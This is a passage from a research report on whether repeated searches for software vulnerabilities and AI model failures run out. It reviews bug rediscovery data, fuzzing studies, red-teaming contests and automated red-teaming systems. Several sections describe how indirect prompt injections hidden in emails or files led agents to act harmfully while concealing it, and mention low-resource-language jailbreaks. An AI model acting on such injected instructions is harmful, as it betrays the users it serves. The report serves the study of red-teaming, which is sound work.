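The last three rows cover the same exploits, but the rate rises from under 1% to about 40% as the period gets longer. For the other rows, the period ends when the company publishes a fix, since hardly anyone reports a bug that is already public. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If the companies had left the bugs open for longer, the rates would almost certainly have been higher.

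The bugs also differ, because a private group that builds exploits has good reason to keep the ones it expects to last, while a bounty programme receives whatever people find. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. If a foreign intelligence service had found the same vulnerability and kept quiet, they would have counted it as undiscovered.

The data behind the yearly figure of 5.76% can also support a much higher rediscovery rate. Assuming a constant yearly risk, Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before an outsider discloses its vulnerability. That implies a yearly risk of about 13%, more than double their headline figure and close to the rate that Herr and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, since 5.76% is the median over many separate years and the survival estimate uses only 127 of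 the exploits.

Even deciding what counts as a duplicate was difficult. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the first version of their count. In the revised version, they explain that many "duplicates" in Chrome's database came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. They checked the records by hand and kept only those with two different reporters, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about 3 percentage points.

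They still counted two people who ran the same testing tool as two parties. This makes sense for judging whether an attacker might find the bug, because attackers can download the tool too. It is less suitable for estimating how many bugs remain, because two people running the same program have not really searched independently.

Applying the formulas from the previous section to these rates could greatly overestimate the number of undiscovered bugs. The formulas assume that every team has a fair chance of reporting every bug, but here each fix ended the search for that bug, often within weeks. Many bugs have only one finder because the company repaired them before a second person could find them. If 12.7% of the known bugs had exactly two finders and the rest had one, Chao2 would estimate at least 300 undiscovered bugs for every 100 known ones.

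### Does finding bugs use them up?

In 2004, Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes is a good idea. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) summarises the problem: removing one bug changes little if the program is full of them, and finding a bug is worth less if someone else would have found it anyway.

A large overlap between the bugs that different searchers find suggests that there are few bugs to find, so each fix removes a meaningful share of them. Ozment gave his rediscovery figure of just under 8% in a reply to Rescorla, who doubted that finding and fixing vulnerabilities did much good in the long run.

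Experts have long disagreed about whether software vulnerabilities are scarce or plentiful. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) contrasts the views of security writers Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier. Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for someone to buy up the world's supply. Schneier called them plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the many easy ones would still make software much safer. His view resembles the example of the chatbot with 20 easy and 80 hard failures.

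Spring argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is unlimited for practical purposes. He starts from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing. It implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. So no general method can list every vulnerability in every program.

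The theorem is a good reason to distrust a claim that a large program has no vulnerabilities left, but it does not establish how many remain. Engineers can prove that a particular small program has a particular property, and a program can be free of bugs even if no general method could confirm it. Spring's conclusion about real software must therefore also rest on how complicated that software is and how much unpredictable input it receives.

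Rediscovery rates can't settle the dispute either. Ablon and Bogart point out that researchers using the same techniques could often find the same vulnerabilities, even deeply buried ones. They also mention a study that put the density of reported vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD at no more than 0.033 per thousand lines of code. That figure covers only vulnerabilities reported by 2006. Twenty years later, an AI model found another long-lived bug in OpenBSD.

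### Running the same search for years

Continuous fuzzing shows more directly how bugs are depleted, because the fuzzer stays roughly the same, while human searchers may leave for better-paid work. Google's OSS-Fuzz fuzzes important open-source projects, usually for a short time once a day.

In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.12 million of these sessions in 878 projects, each with at least a year of records. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which the fuzzers found a bug that developers later fixed.

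| Session | Projects in which the fuzzers found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions, up to the 2,263rd | 2.19% (median) |

The first two sessions evidently caught bugs that were already in the code before the projects joined. After 26 sessions, most of the easy-to-find bugs had been found. But the rate then held at a low level for thousands of sessions. At one session a day, a rate of 2.19% means about eight sessions a year with a new bug.

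The projects kept changing, so the continued discoveries do not show that the old code contained an endless supply of bugs. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Their own data also suggest a link between bugs and new code. The share of the code that the fuzzers ran had gone down in 28% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 18% of those that found nothing. Such a drop probably means that developers had just added a lot of new code. Plausibly, the fuzzers quickly found most of the bugs they could easily reach in the old code, and after that found mostly new ones. To learn how many bugs remained in the old code, someone would have had to keep fuzzing a version that did not change.

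Across all projects together, the share of code that the fuzzers reached rose steadily with the number of sessions (correlation 0.96), but within the typical project the correlation was close to zero.

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, studied 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that bugs in individual projects were often discovered in bursts, with long quiet periods in between. This is partly because OSS-Fuzz gives more computing time to searches that are currently reaching new code, which makes the bursts steeper and the quiet periods flatter. A developer who stopped fuzzing after a few quiet months could have missed the next burst, as with the false plateaus in Böhme's experiments.

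Some bugs also keep fuzzers from finding others. If a program crashes at the same place almost every time, the fuzzers rarely reach the code beyond that point. Of the 16,211 bugs that the service checked for this problem, 11% were such "fuzz blockers". Until someone fixes the crash, a log full of repeats of it may therefore provide very little information about the rest of the program. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix fuzz blockers, compared with 4 days for other bugs.

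### Linux and Firefox in 2026

By 2026, language models could read code well enough to be used in the search for bugs. They made plausible bug reports easy to produce, but somebody still had to check them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes what checking involves for the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. A maintainer may have to work through unfamiliar code, try to reproduce the problem and check which versions it affects, even if the report turns out to be wrong. A duplicate can take nearly as much effort, because the maintainer has to understand it before recognising it.

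In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, complained that different people using the same tools were sending in duplicate reports. The number of recorded vulnerabilities in the kernel had still risen by September, and the project changed its rules for reporting them.

This is weaker evidence than a proper count, because a complaint doesn't give a duplicate rate and the number of recorded vulnerabilities depends partly on what developers choose to record. Still, the order of events is a reason not to treat a large number of duplicates as a sign that the search is nearly over.

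A new kind of searcher found more bugs in Firefox, which was already heavily tested and had a bounty programme and its own fuzzing system. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic spent two weeks searching it with its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 separate reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly severe.

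Mozilla later reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them highly severe. In April 2026, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources.

These numbers suggest that earlier searches had left many serious bugs in Firefox, but they don't clearly show why the new search did so well. The models may find kinds of bugs that fuzzers and people tend to miss, which would make this a case of evaluator diversity. But Mozilla also ran the search on many machines at once, using a system built on top of its existing fuzzing tools, so some of the gain may come from greater effort. Some of the bugs may also have been in recent code. A fair test would have given the old methods the same amount of computing and staff time and compared the results.

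Another Anthropic result complicates the case for using different searchers. In a search of OpenBSD, a thousand runs of the same system with Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the best-known bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance. A single searcher can evidently keep finding bugs if it takes a different path each time. The important thing is how much the searches differ, and using different searchers is only one way to vary them.

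The evidence from Linux and Firefox makes it quite believable that a program can have many duplicate findings and still have many bugs left to find. The duplicates are concentrated among bugs that popular tools find easily, while finding the rest takes a different tool or much more effort. The discovery formula predicts the same pattern whenever some failures are much easier to find than others.

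### Where software is a poor guide to AI models

**Software bugs are easier to count than AI failures.** If one repair gets rid of two crashes, most engineers will agree that they were the same bug. One exception, from Spring, is a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks, which is a vulnerability only if the owner meant it for local use. Such cases are common with AI models, because whether an answer counts as a failure often depends on what the operator wanted.

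The rediscovery rate depends heavily on how the testers group their findings. In the bank's log of twelve reports, three of the eight behaviours were found by more than one team, a rate of 38%. The rate is 50% if the engineer groups the reports by repair, 100% if by class, and zero if by wording. So we can't expect red teams to have a rate similar to the 12.7% for browsers and phones.

**Developers can usually fix software bugs one at a time.** A patch removes one bug and leaves most of the program unchanged. The developer of a language model is more likely to respond to a failure with further training or a new filter, which can change many answers at once and may only make the failure rarer. People stop reporting a bug once a company patches it, but if a failure survives in a model, they can keep filing duplicate reports of it for as long as they test that model. We should therefore expect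 red teams to file more duplicates than bounty hunters do, even if the model and the software have the same number of failures left to find.

**Most software bugs recur when someone repeats the input.** Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs as "flaky", meaning that the same input did not reliably trigger them. The true share is probably higher, since OSS-Fuzz ignores most bugs that it can't reproduce. Flaky bugs took a median of 34 days to detect, compared with 4 days for the others, and developers had left 86% of them unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

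Language models commonly fail on some attempts and not others. If a failure appears in one conversation out of fifty, a second team needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A team that tests for it five times and gets only good answers could easily report that the developer has fixed it.

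## Do different human red teams find different failures in AI models?

The closest equivalent to a bug bounty programme for AI models is a public red-teaming contest, in which hundreds or thousands of people attack the same models for prizes. Organisers of recent contests have published data on how often participants succeeded, but much less on how often two people found the same failure. This section therefore also draws on smaller studies that varied the testers or their instructions.

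### What the crowds achieved

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large effort by the AI company Anthropic, which paid crowdworkers to attack language models. Testers with limited time kept returning to the same easy risk area. According to Feffer and colleagues, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks so that others could use them to test their own models. Each attack is a conversation, so the total measures effort, not the number of failures.

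Later contests targeted AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as send emails or edit files. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest on the same platform. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

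| | Contest of 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The last row combines models with very different success rates. In the later contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate also depends on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7% for the 2025 contest because it divides by user sessions rather than attempts.

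The main results of both contests don't include how many distinct failures participants found or how many of those failures more than one participant found.

### Why a straight line of successes is not a discovery curve

Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts. For all 13 models, total successes rose in a roughly straight line until the end of the contest. If every success were a new failure, this would be good evidence that the search was far from saturated.

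But a single failure can produce the same line. If one well-known message triggers it 3% of the time, participants who send it will succeed about 30 times in 1,000 attempts and 300 times in 10,000.

The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to an earlier one for the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. For several models, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered an effective strategy and were reusing it. If so, the steepest parts of the line contain the largest share of near-duplicates, although they look like the periods when participants were discovering new failures fastest.

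The number of failures a red team finds depends on how we count them. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with almost the same text. The largest group had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That is 63 failures if we count each wording separately, 21 if we count by scenario, and one if a single repair would block the shared template.

Their count of strategies is just as flexible. They had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, which produced over 150,000 descriptions. Automatic grouping reduced these to nearly 1,000 clusters, and a second model and a manual check reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. The list is convenient for comparing models, but it is short because the researchers wanted a short list, so it can't show how many different ideas the crowd had.

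In the 2025 contest, participants made every model fail in all 44 scenarios. The contest therefore looks completely saturated when failures are grouped by scenario, but the organisers had chosen the scenarios in advance and participants could not add new ones. In the later contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of them, after about 12,000 attempts.

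To get a real discovery curve, the organisers would need to list which participants triggered which failures and state how broadly they grouped similar failures. They probably have the records for this, since they could trace groups of similar attacks to individual people. They could then estimate how many failures remain undiscovered from the number found by only one participant and the number found by exactly two.

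Prizes would still affect the estimate, because the number of duplicates would depend partly on how the organisers split the money. The 2025 contest paid for the total number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to make a model fail. The prizes for total successes and speed encourage participants to reuse a working template wherever possible, while the prizes for being first encourage them to try something nobody has managed yet.

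### What one more participant adds

Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across at least three scenarios. A single participant wrote all the attacks in each of the four groups that worked in the most scenarios, including the group of 63. Nine people contributed to the fifth. This suggests that individual testers can greatly affect which failures a red team finds. Without one person, the contest might have ended before anyone found the template that worked in 21 scenarios.

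The method favours this result, though, because it links attacks whose texts are very similar. One person's copies of their own template will nearly always be more alike than two people's versions of the same idea. Some of the other participants may have had the same idea but worded it differently.

A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a hundred typical newcomers might add less than one exceptional newcomer. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many people attacked a model and how often attacks on it succeeded. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a range too narrow to show what a much bigger crowd would do.

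A smaller contest shows more clearly how much task difficulty can vary. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day event in September 2025 with 217 active players and 11 tasks. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one.

A task that two thirds of players fail to solve is still easy for a group. If each player independently has a 34% chance of solving it, the probability that ten players all fail is 0.66¹⁰, or about 1.6%. Some players may also have left before reaching the last task, in which case the success rate among those who tried it was higher. Contests with prepared tasks therefore help little in estimating how many failures only one tester in a thousand would find, and those failures are the most likely to remain after many teams have searched.

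### Different models, the same failure

Teams that test different models can still duplicate each other's work. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all 13 contest models and two others. Of the 44 attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

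*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same asymmetry for models from 2025, and also that models from the same developer tended to fail in similar ways. Ten teams testing ten models are therefore conducting overlapping searches, especially if several of the models come from one company.

This could be a reason to test the strongest model first, because the failures found there will often apply to the others. But that would be slow, since contest participants averaged about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could reuse an attack on other models during the contest, which may have made failures look more widely shared than they would be among isolated teams.

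The two contests also overlap. A strategy that the 2025 paper describes as common had the highest success rate in the later contest. Either participants had learned it from earlier contests or they rediscovered a weakness that newer models still had. Duplicates would increase in either case, but they would be evidence about the models only if participants had rediscovered the weakness.

### Giving every tester a different assignment

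The contests let people choose where to look, but in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) told testers where to look. The 225 recruited testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models in January 2024.

Before each conversation, a program randomly assembled new instructions that specified which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how forcefully to do so, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The tester then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. Conversations averaged 16 turns, and the researchers paid testers by the hour so that they wouldn't gain by rushing.

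To see how this affected coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with three other collections: the Anthropic attacks from 2022, conversations from a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, and ordinary conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each collection, converted them into points on a map where similar texts lie close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters. Reviewers labeled each cluster.

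The table shows the three largest clusters in each collection, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Collection | Largest clusters | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and stories | 43% |
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |
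| Flagged by users | Advice; software and images; refusals and AI training | 55% |

The three red-teaming efforts concentrated on very different subjects. We can measure the overlap between two collections by taking the smaller of their shares of conversations in each cluster and adding these up. The overlap is 100% if both spread their conversations across clusters in the same way, and 0% if they share no clusters. It is 37% for Anthropic and DEF CON, 41% for Anthropic and STAR, and 34% for DEF CON and STAR.

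This is fairly strong evidence that different red-teaming exercises probe different areas. However, the exercises also used different models, instructions and rewards, and the clusters may partly reflect how each model writes, so the evidence does not show that the differences come from the people involved. The figures also cover all the sampled conversations, including those in which the model did nothing wrong.

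Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't lead to broader coverage than structured ones. By the measure in the table, STAR was slightly more concentrated than the Anthropic collection and clearly more concentrated than DEF CON. STAR's assignments let its designers control which topics were covered. They got the conversations about gender, race and medicine that they wanted, whereas the other two exercises concentrated on areas that their organisers had not singled out.

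### What all three exercises missed

The three red-teaming efforts all largely missed some kinds of conversation that users often flagged. Almost half (49%) of the conversations flagged by users fall into three clusters, labelled advice, software and images, and inability to respond, compared with fewer than 1% of the red-teaming conversations.

Part of this gap is to be expected. For example, STAR's testers could not upload files, so they had little chance of finding problems with images. Red teams also don't usually look for failures to answer, which are more of a nuisance than a danger. But advice alone makes up 30% of the flagged conversations and under 1% of the red-team conversations, and bad advice can do harm.

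A fourth exercise based on the same idea of what a red team is for would probably miss these failures too, whoever took part. Weidinger and colleagues note that none of the red-teaming collections fully overlapped with what users had flagged.

### Who finds a failure and who recognises one

When STAR's instructions named a target group, members of that group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the other half. The researchers expected members to attack more realistically because they would know the relevant stereotypes better.

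Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often their attacks succeeded, on either measure of success. Members made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29%. When breaking any rule counted as success, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders.

The null result is about how often members and outsiders succeeded, so the two groups may still have found different failures, like the equally productive specialist teams in the earlier example. To find out, someone would have to sort each group's successful conversations into distinct failures and compare the two lists.

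Matching had a clearer effect on the people who judged the conversations. Judges from the targeted group decided that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for other judges is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables, so the gap is probably six or seven percentage points. The gap was nine or ten points for hate speech alone, and too small to be significant for stereotypes.

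Two red teams could hold the same conversations and still report different failures. Judges from the targeted group seemed to object more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Using only judges from the targeted group would therefore miss some failures that outsiders would report.

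The random assignments also revealed that the model's tendency to produce stereotypes and hate speech depended on combinations of race and gender, in ways that their separate effects did not fully explain. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. A team that tested race and gender separately would have had trouble seeing this.

Matching can also reduce coverage. Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people as they had planned, and the number of conversations about those groups fell short of the target.

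### Experts, amateurs and languages

In the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, subject experts chose different risks than crowdworkers did and explored them in more detail. Expertise may not explain all of this difference, because the experts also had fewer limits on time and computing power, and some of them could use versions of the model without its usual safeguards. A crowdworker with a month and the same access might have found much of what the experts found. A study measuring the effect of expertise would need to give both groups the same model, hours and instructions.

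Even expert testers can miss problems. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a developer of an AI therapy service describes how psychologists helped to test it. The psychologists knew the standard questionnaires, but not how people react when a chatbot asks the questions. Users often became impatient or confused, so the team shortened the questionnaires. An ordinary user might well have noticed this problem before a psychologist did.

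Language may matter more than any of these differences. Weidinger and colleagues point out that most red-teaming is in English. They cite a 2024 paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach, *Low-resource languages jailbreak GPT-4*, which reports that using languages with relatively little text available for training can get past the model's safeguards.

STAR's testers differed in race, gender, age, religion and disability, but they all lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English, so they could not have found failures that appear only in other languages.

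### A null result for mixed teams

The largest direct test of whether mixed teams do better comes from computer security. Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop game with 948 players. Each team spent a limited budget over four rounds on defences for a small hydroelectric company. On some teams, everyone had the same kind of job, such as security specialist or police officer, while other teams were mixed.

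Mixed teams did no better than teams with one kind of expertise. The company went bust in 32% of the mixed teams' games and 28% of the other teams' games, a difference that was not significant. Shreeve and colleagues also scored each team's diversity with the Shannon index, which rises with the number of professions in a team and how evenly they are represented. Among the teams that avoided going bust, the correlation between diversity and final score was 0.11, also not significant.

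A modest benefit is still possible, but a large one seems unlikely in this game. With about 146 teams still in business, the data are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.05 and 0.27.

The players' choices help explain why. All 208 teams bought a firewall for each of the company's two sites, typically in the first or second round. Recordings of eight teams, all made up of security specialists, suggest that these choices came largely from habit. Players said you simply have to have a firewall, and they rarely discussed what it would protect. People in different professions had evidently absorbed the same basic advice, so mixing professions on a team added little variety to its ideas.

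Choosing defences also differs from finding failures because a team in the game has to agree on one set of purchases, so a player's unusual idea has no effect if the others outvote her. In a red team, she can try the idea herself, and her findings are logged along with everyone else's. Diversity could therefore help red teams even though it didn't help these players. A red team loses this advantage if it plans every attack together, which is a good reason to let testers work separately at first.

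### People, instructions, access and time

Claims that diversity helps red teams usually refer to the people on the team, but their instructions, access and working time can also differ. Ten very different people who each have an hour and the same list of prompts may search in less varied ways than one person with ten different assignments.

The evidence for varying testers' instructions is stronger than the evidence for varying the testers themselves. STAR's testers explored the areas they were assigned, while matching them to the targeted group had no measurable effect on their success. The case for varying the judges is also reasonably good, since their backgrounds affected which conversations counted as failures. Access and time probably matter a great deal, judging by the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, but none of those exercises varied them separately. An organiser with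 a small budget should probably vary the assignments first, then the judges.

This advice assumes that the organiser wants to find as much as possible, but the employer often has other goals, and it decides what testers may look at, when they start and what happens to their reports.

### How employers narrow the search

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, specialist contractors, universities and government projects. The sample is small, and the researchers found part of it through participants' contacts, so the study can't establish how common any practice is. But the interviews show several ways a search can stop producing new failures while the model still has many.

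Red teams that work from a list of targets can find only what is on the list, however thoroughly they search. One tester's team of four, which tested a program that writes comments on a social media platform, divided a list of keywords among themselves, and their discussions did not go beyond the assigned words. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them.

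Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is very expensive, so managers have a reason to prefer that testers find only small problems. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win.

**Familiarity.** Internal testers often work closely with the people who train the model. One participant said that these testers then look for bugs that follow from the training method and become less creative. Outsiders could benefit from not knowing the training method, but they would also need time to learn things that internal testers already know.

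**Instructions to be original.** A manager told one red team to use its imagination and avoid strategies already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. This instruction may produce more new findings, but it means nobody checks whether the fixes work. It also keeps duplicates out of the log, which distorts any estimate of how many failures remain.

One project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and in another the entire red team was four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually assigned women to test pornographic content after men had complained about its effects or left. The red team's makeup changed because of who was willing to stay in the job, not because anyone had decided who would find the most failures.

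In the most serious case, a red team testing weather prediction software paused the sensors connected to the AI system. The team had also made the system generate false disaster warnings, which the company's leaders at first considered using for publicity. Later the leaders became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, and the testers disabled the features the attacks depended on. The defenders still could not fix the underlying weakness, but the team's reports alone would have shown new findings coming to an end.

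## Do automated red teams keep finding new failures?

Developers increasingly use one language model to test another. Human red teams run out of time, patience or permission, whereas a program can keep testing for as long as developers pay for the computing power. The number of tests is then no longer the main limit. But the tests must differ enough to find distinct failures, and automated testers tend to repeat similar tests.

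### How one model tests another

Most automated red teams run a loop of four steps. For the bank's chatbot, it would look like this:

1. Propose: a language model, the tester, writes a message intended to make the chatbot fail.
2. Run: a program sends the message to the chatbot and records the answer.
3. Judge: another model decides whether the answer is a failure and how serious it is.
4. Learn: the program uses the verdict to choose or improve the next message.

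Some systems show the tester the earlier results without changing the tester itself. Others use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the tester to make it more likely to write the kind of message that earned a reward.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research that leaves the tester unchanged. It starts with one test in each of 12 risk categories and then mostly picks categories by Thompson sampling. For each category, with f failures in n tests so far, the program draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), whose average is (f + 1)/(n + 2). It then tests the category with the highest number. The average draw is 0.58 for a category with six failures in ten tests and 0.08 for one with no failures in ten. After a single test without a failure, the average is still 0.33 and the draws vary widely, so the program doesn't drop a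 category too early.

### Why the loop repeats itself

In one CART run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found no failures, and test 13 found the first failure. Of the 87 tests after those 12, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories.

This is a good way to explore a known weakness, but the rule counts every failure, including duplicates. If a category has a single failure that is easy to repeat, its record will stay excellent and the program will keep testing it. If the program counted only new failures, the category's record would get worse as new ones ran out.

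The problem is worse with reinforcement learning. Suppose one template makes the bank's chatbot reveal an address half the time, while unfamiliar approaches work only one time in 20, but each success reveals a different failure. In 100 tests each, the template earns 50 rewards and finds one distinct failure, while the unfamiliar approaches earn five rewards and find five. Training that rewards only success will therefore favour the template.

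OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a tester model called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against only one target. A single automated tester can therefore fill a log with duplicates, as people using the same tools did in their reports to the Linux developers.

### Remedies from 2022 to 2024

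OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that early automated testers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work.

One remedy is to reward novelty as well as success, so that the tester gets a higher reward the more a message differs from earlier ones. The effect depends heavily on how the program combines the two rewards. Suppose each ranges from 0 to 1. If the program adds them, a repeat of an old success earns 1, but so does a completely new message that does nothing. If it multiplies them, both earn 0, and only a new message that works earns anything. The drawback of multiplying is that the tester gets no guidance until its first success.

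OpenAI's method from 2024 also separated choosing goals from writing tests. One model first wrote a varied list of things that the target should not do. The developers then trained another model to make the target do each of them, rewarding it both for achieving the specific goal and for differing from past attempts. The list prevents the second model from earning all its rewards from one goal, and the reward for novelty discourages it from using the same trick for every goal.

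Another remedy is to keep an archive of the best test in each category. The bank could use a grid of six kinds of failure and five types of customer. The program picks a stored message, has the tester model alter it, runs the result and assigns it to one of the 30 cells. The new message replaces the one in that cell only if the judge rates its failure as more serious. A very effective message about addresses therefore can't replace a weaker one about invented fees.

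An archive guarantees variety only along the dimensions its designer chose. Once all 30 cells are full, the search can improve entries but can't add any, and a failure that fits no cell can't be recorded. The same thing happened with the bank's reporting form, which had no box for "other".

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested what such rules contribute. They searched GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for six categories of failure. One rule required varied prompts, and another required failures in most of the categories.

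| Version of the search | Failures | Categories reached | New patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version, up to 1,000 prompts | 47 | 6 | 12 |
| Without the diversity rule | 39 | 4 | 6 |
| Without the coverage rule | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| Up to 2,000 prompts | 49 | 6 | 12 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 | 13 |

Without the coverage rule, the search found almost as many failures, but in only two categories.

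The last two rows come close to a discovery curve. The second thousand prompts added two failures and no new patterns. Without a limit, the search found five more failures than the full version, but this took about 3,700 additional prompts, judging by the published efficiency figures. The search clearly slowed, but the counts are small and come from one model, so they are weak evidence about automated red-teaming in general.

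### New wording, old failure

Novelty scores usually measure differences in text. Wei and colleagues scored novelty by distance from their starting prompts and from known patterns in public benchmarks, and OpenAI's reward depended on how much an attack differed from past ones. These measures are convenient because a program can calculate them without identifying why the target failed.

But as in the bank's log, different wording doesn't always mean a different failure. A formal letter and a rhyming Polish poem that both ask for a customer's address share almost no text, but both succeed because the same access check is missing. Two other messages might differ by one word and cause failures for unrelated reasons. A search that maximises distance would keep both requests for the address and might discard one of the near-identical messages, even though that pair provides more information about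 the chatbot.

Human testers' results have the same problem, as the 63 near-identical attacks from one contest participant showed. The problem is worse in an automated search because the program is designed to raise its novelty score, and if that score rewards unusual wording, the program will learn to produce it.

The bank could check this by repairing one failure and replaying every successful message. Those that stopped working probably had the same cause. This is slower than measuring text and requires access to the system. It would be easier to have people group a random sample of the successes by behaviour and count how many of those groups the novelty score had split or merged.

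### What adaptive testing adds to a fixed list

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying the test cases it started from. Their most detailed experiment targeted Kimi K2.6, a language model from China. Seven models took turns as tester and as judge, giving 49 combinations. Replaying the fixed tests produced failures in 0% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the judge, while CART produced them in 8.1% to 77%.

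Even the weakest combination did better than any replay, so the model was clearly less safe than a good result on the fixed tests would suggest. A team that kept replaying those tests would soon have stopped finding anything new. The size of the gain is less certain. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and an adaptive search is designed to return to areas where the target fails, so it will produce a high failure rate even if it finds the same few failures repeatedly.

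In another of their results, with GPT-5.5 as the tester, the share of tests that produced a failure levelled off as the run got longer. Averaged over the seven judges, it was 57.73% after 225 tests and 57.83% after 285. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the estimated failure rate is stable. A stable rate doesn't show saturation, because about 35 of the last 60 tests still produced failures. As with the contest successes, the rate doesn't show how many of those were duplicates.

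The model that wrote the tests affected the failure rate far more than the model that judged them. Differences between testers accounted for 74% of the variation across the 49 combinations, differences between judges for 6%, and particular pairings for the rest. The failure rate averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as tester and between 13% and 26% with each of the other six. Changing the tester may be an easy way to restart a stalled search, but to confirm that, someone would need to check whether GPT-5.5 found failures the other testers missed or just triggered the same ones more often.

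The choice of judge still affected individual results. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the failure rate was 28% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of this gap may come from some judges being stricter, and part from the search, since each verdict influenced the next test. All seven judges gave similar verdicts on the replayed tests, but nearly all of those answers were safe, so there were few borderline cases where verdicts could differ.

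### Training the attacker and the defender together

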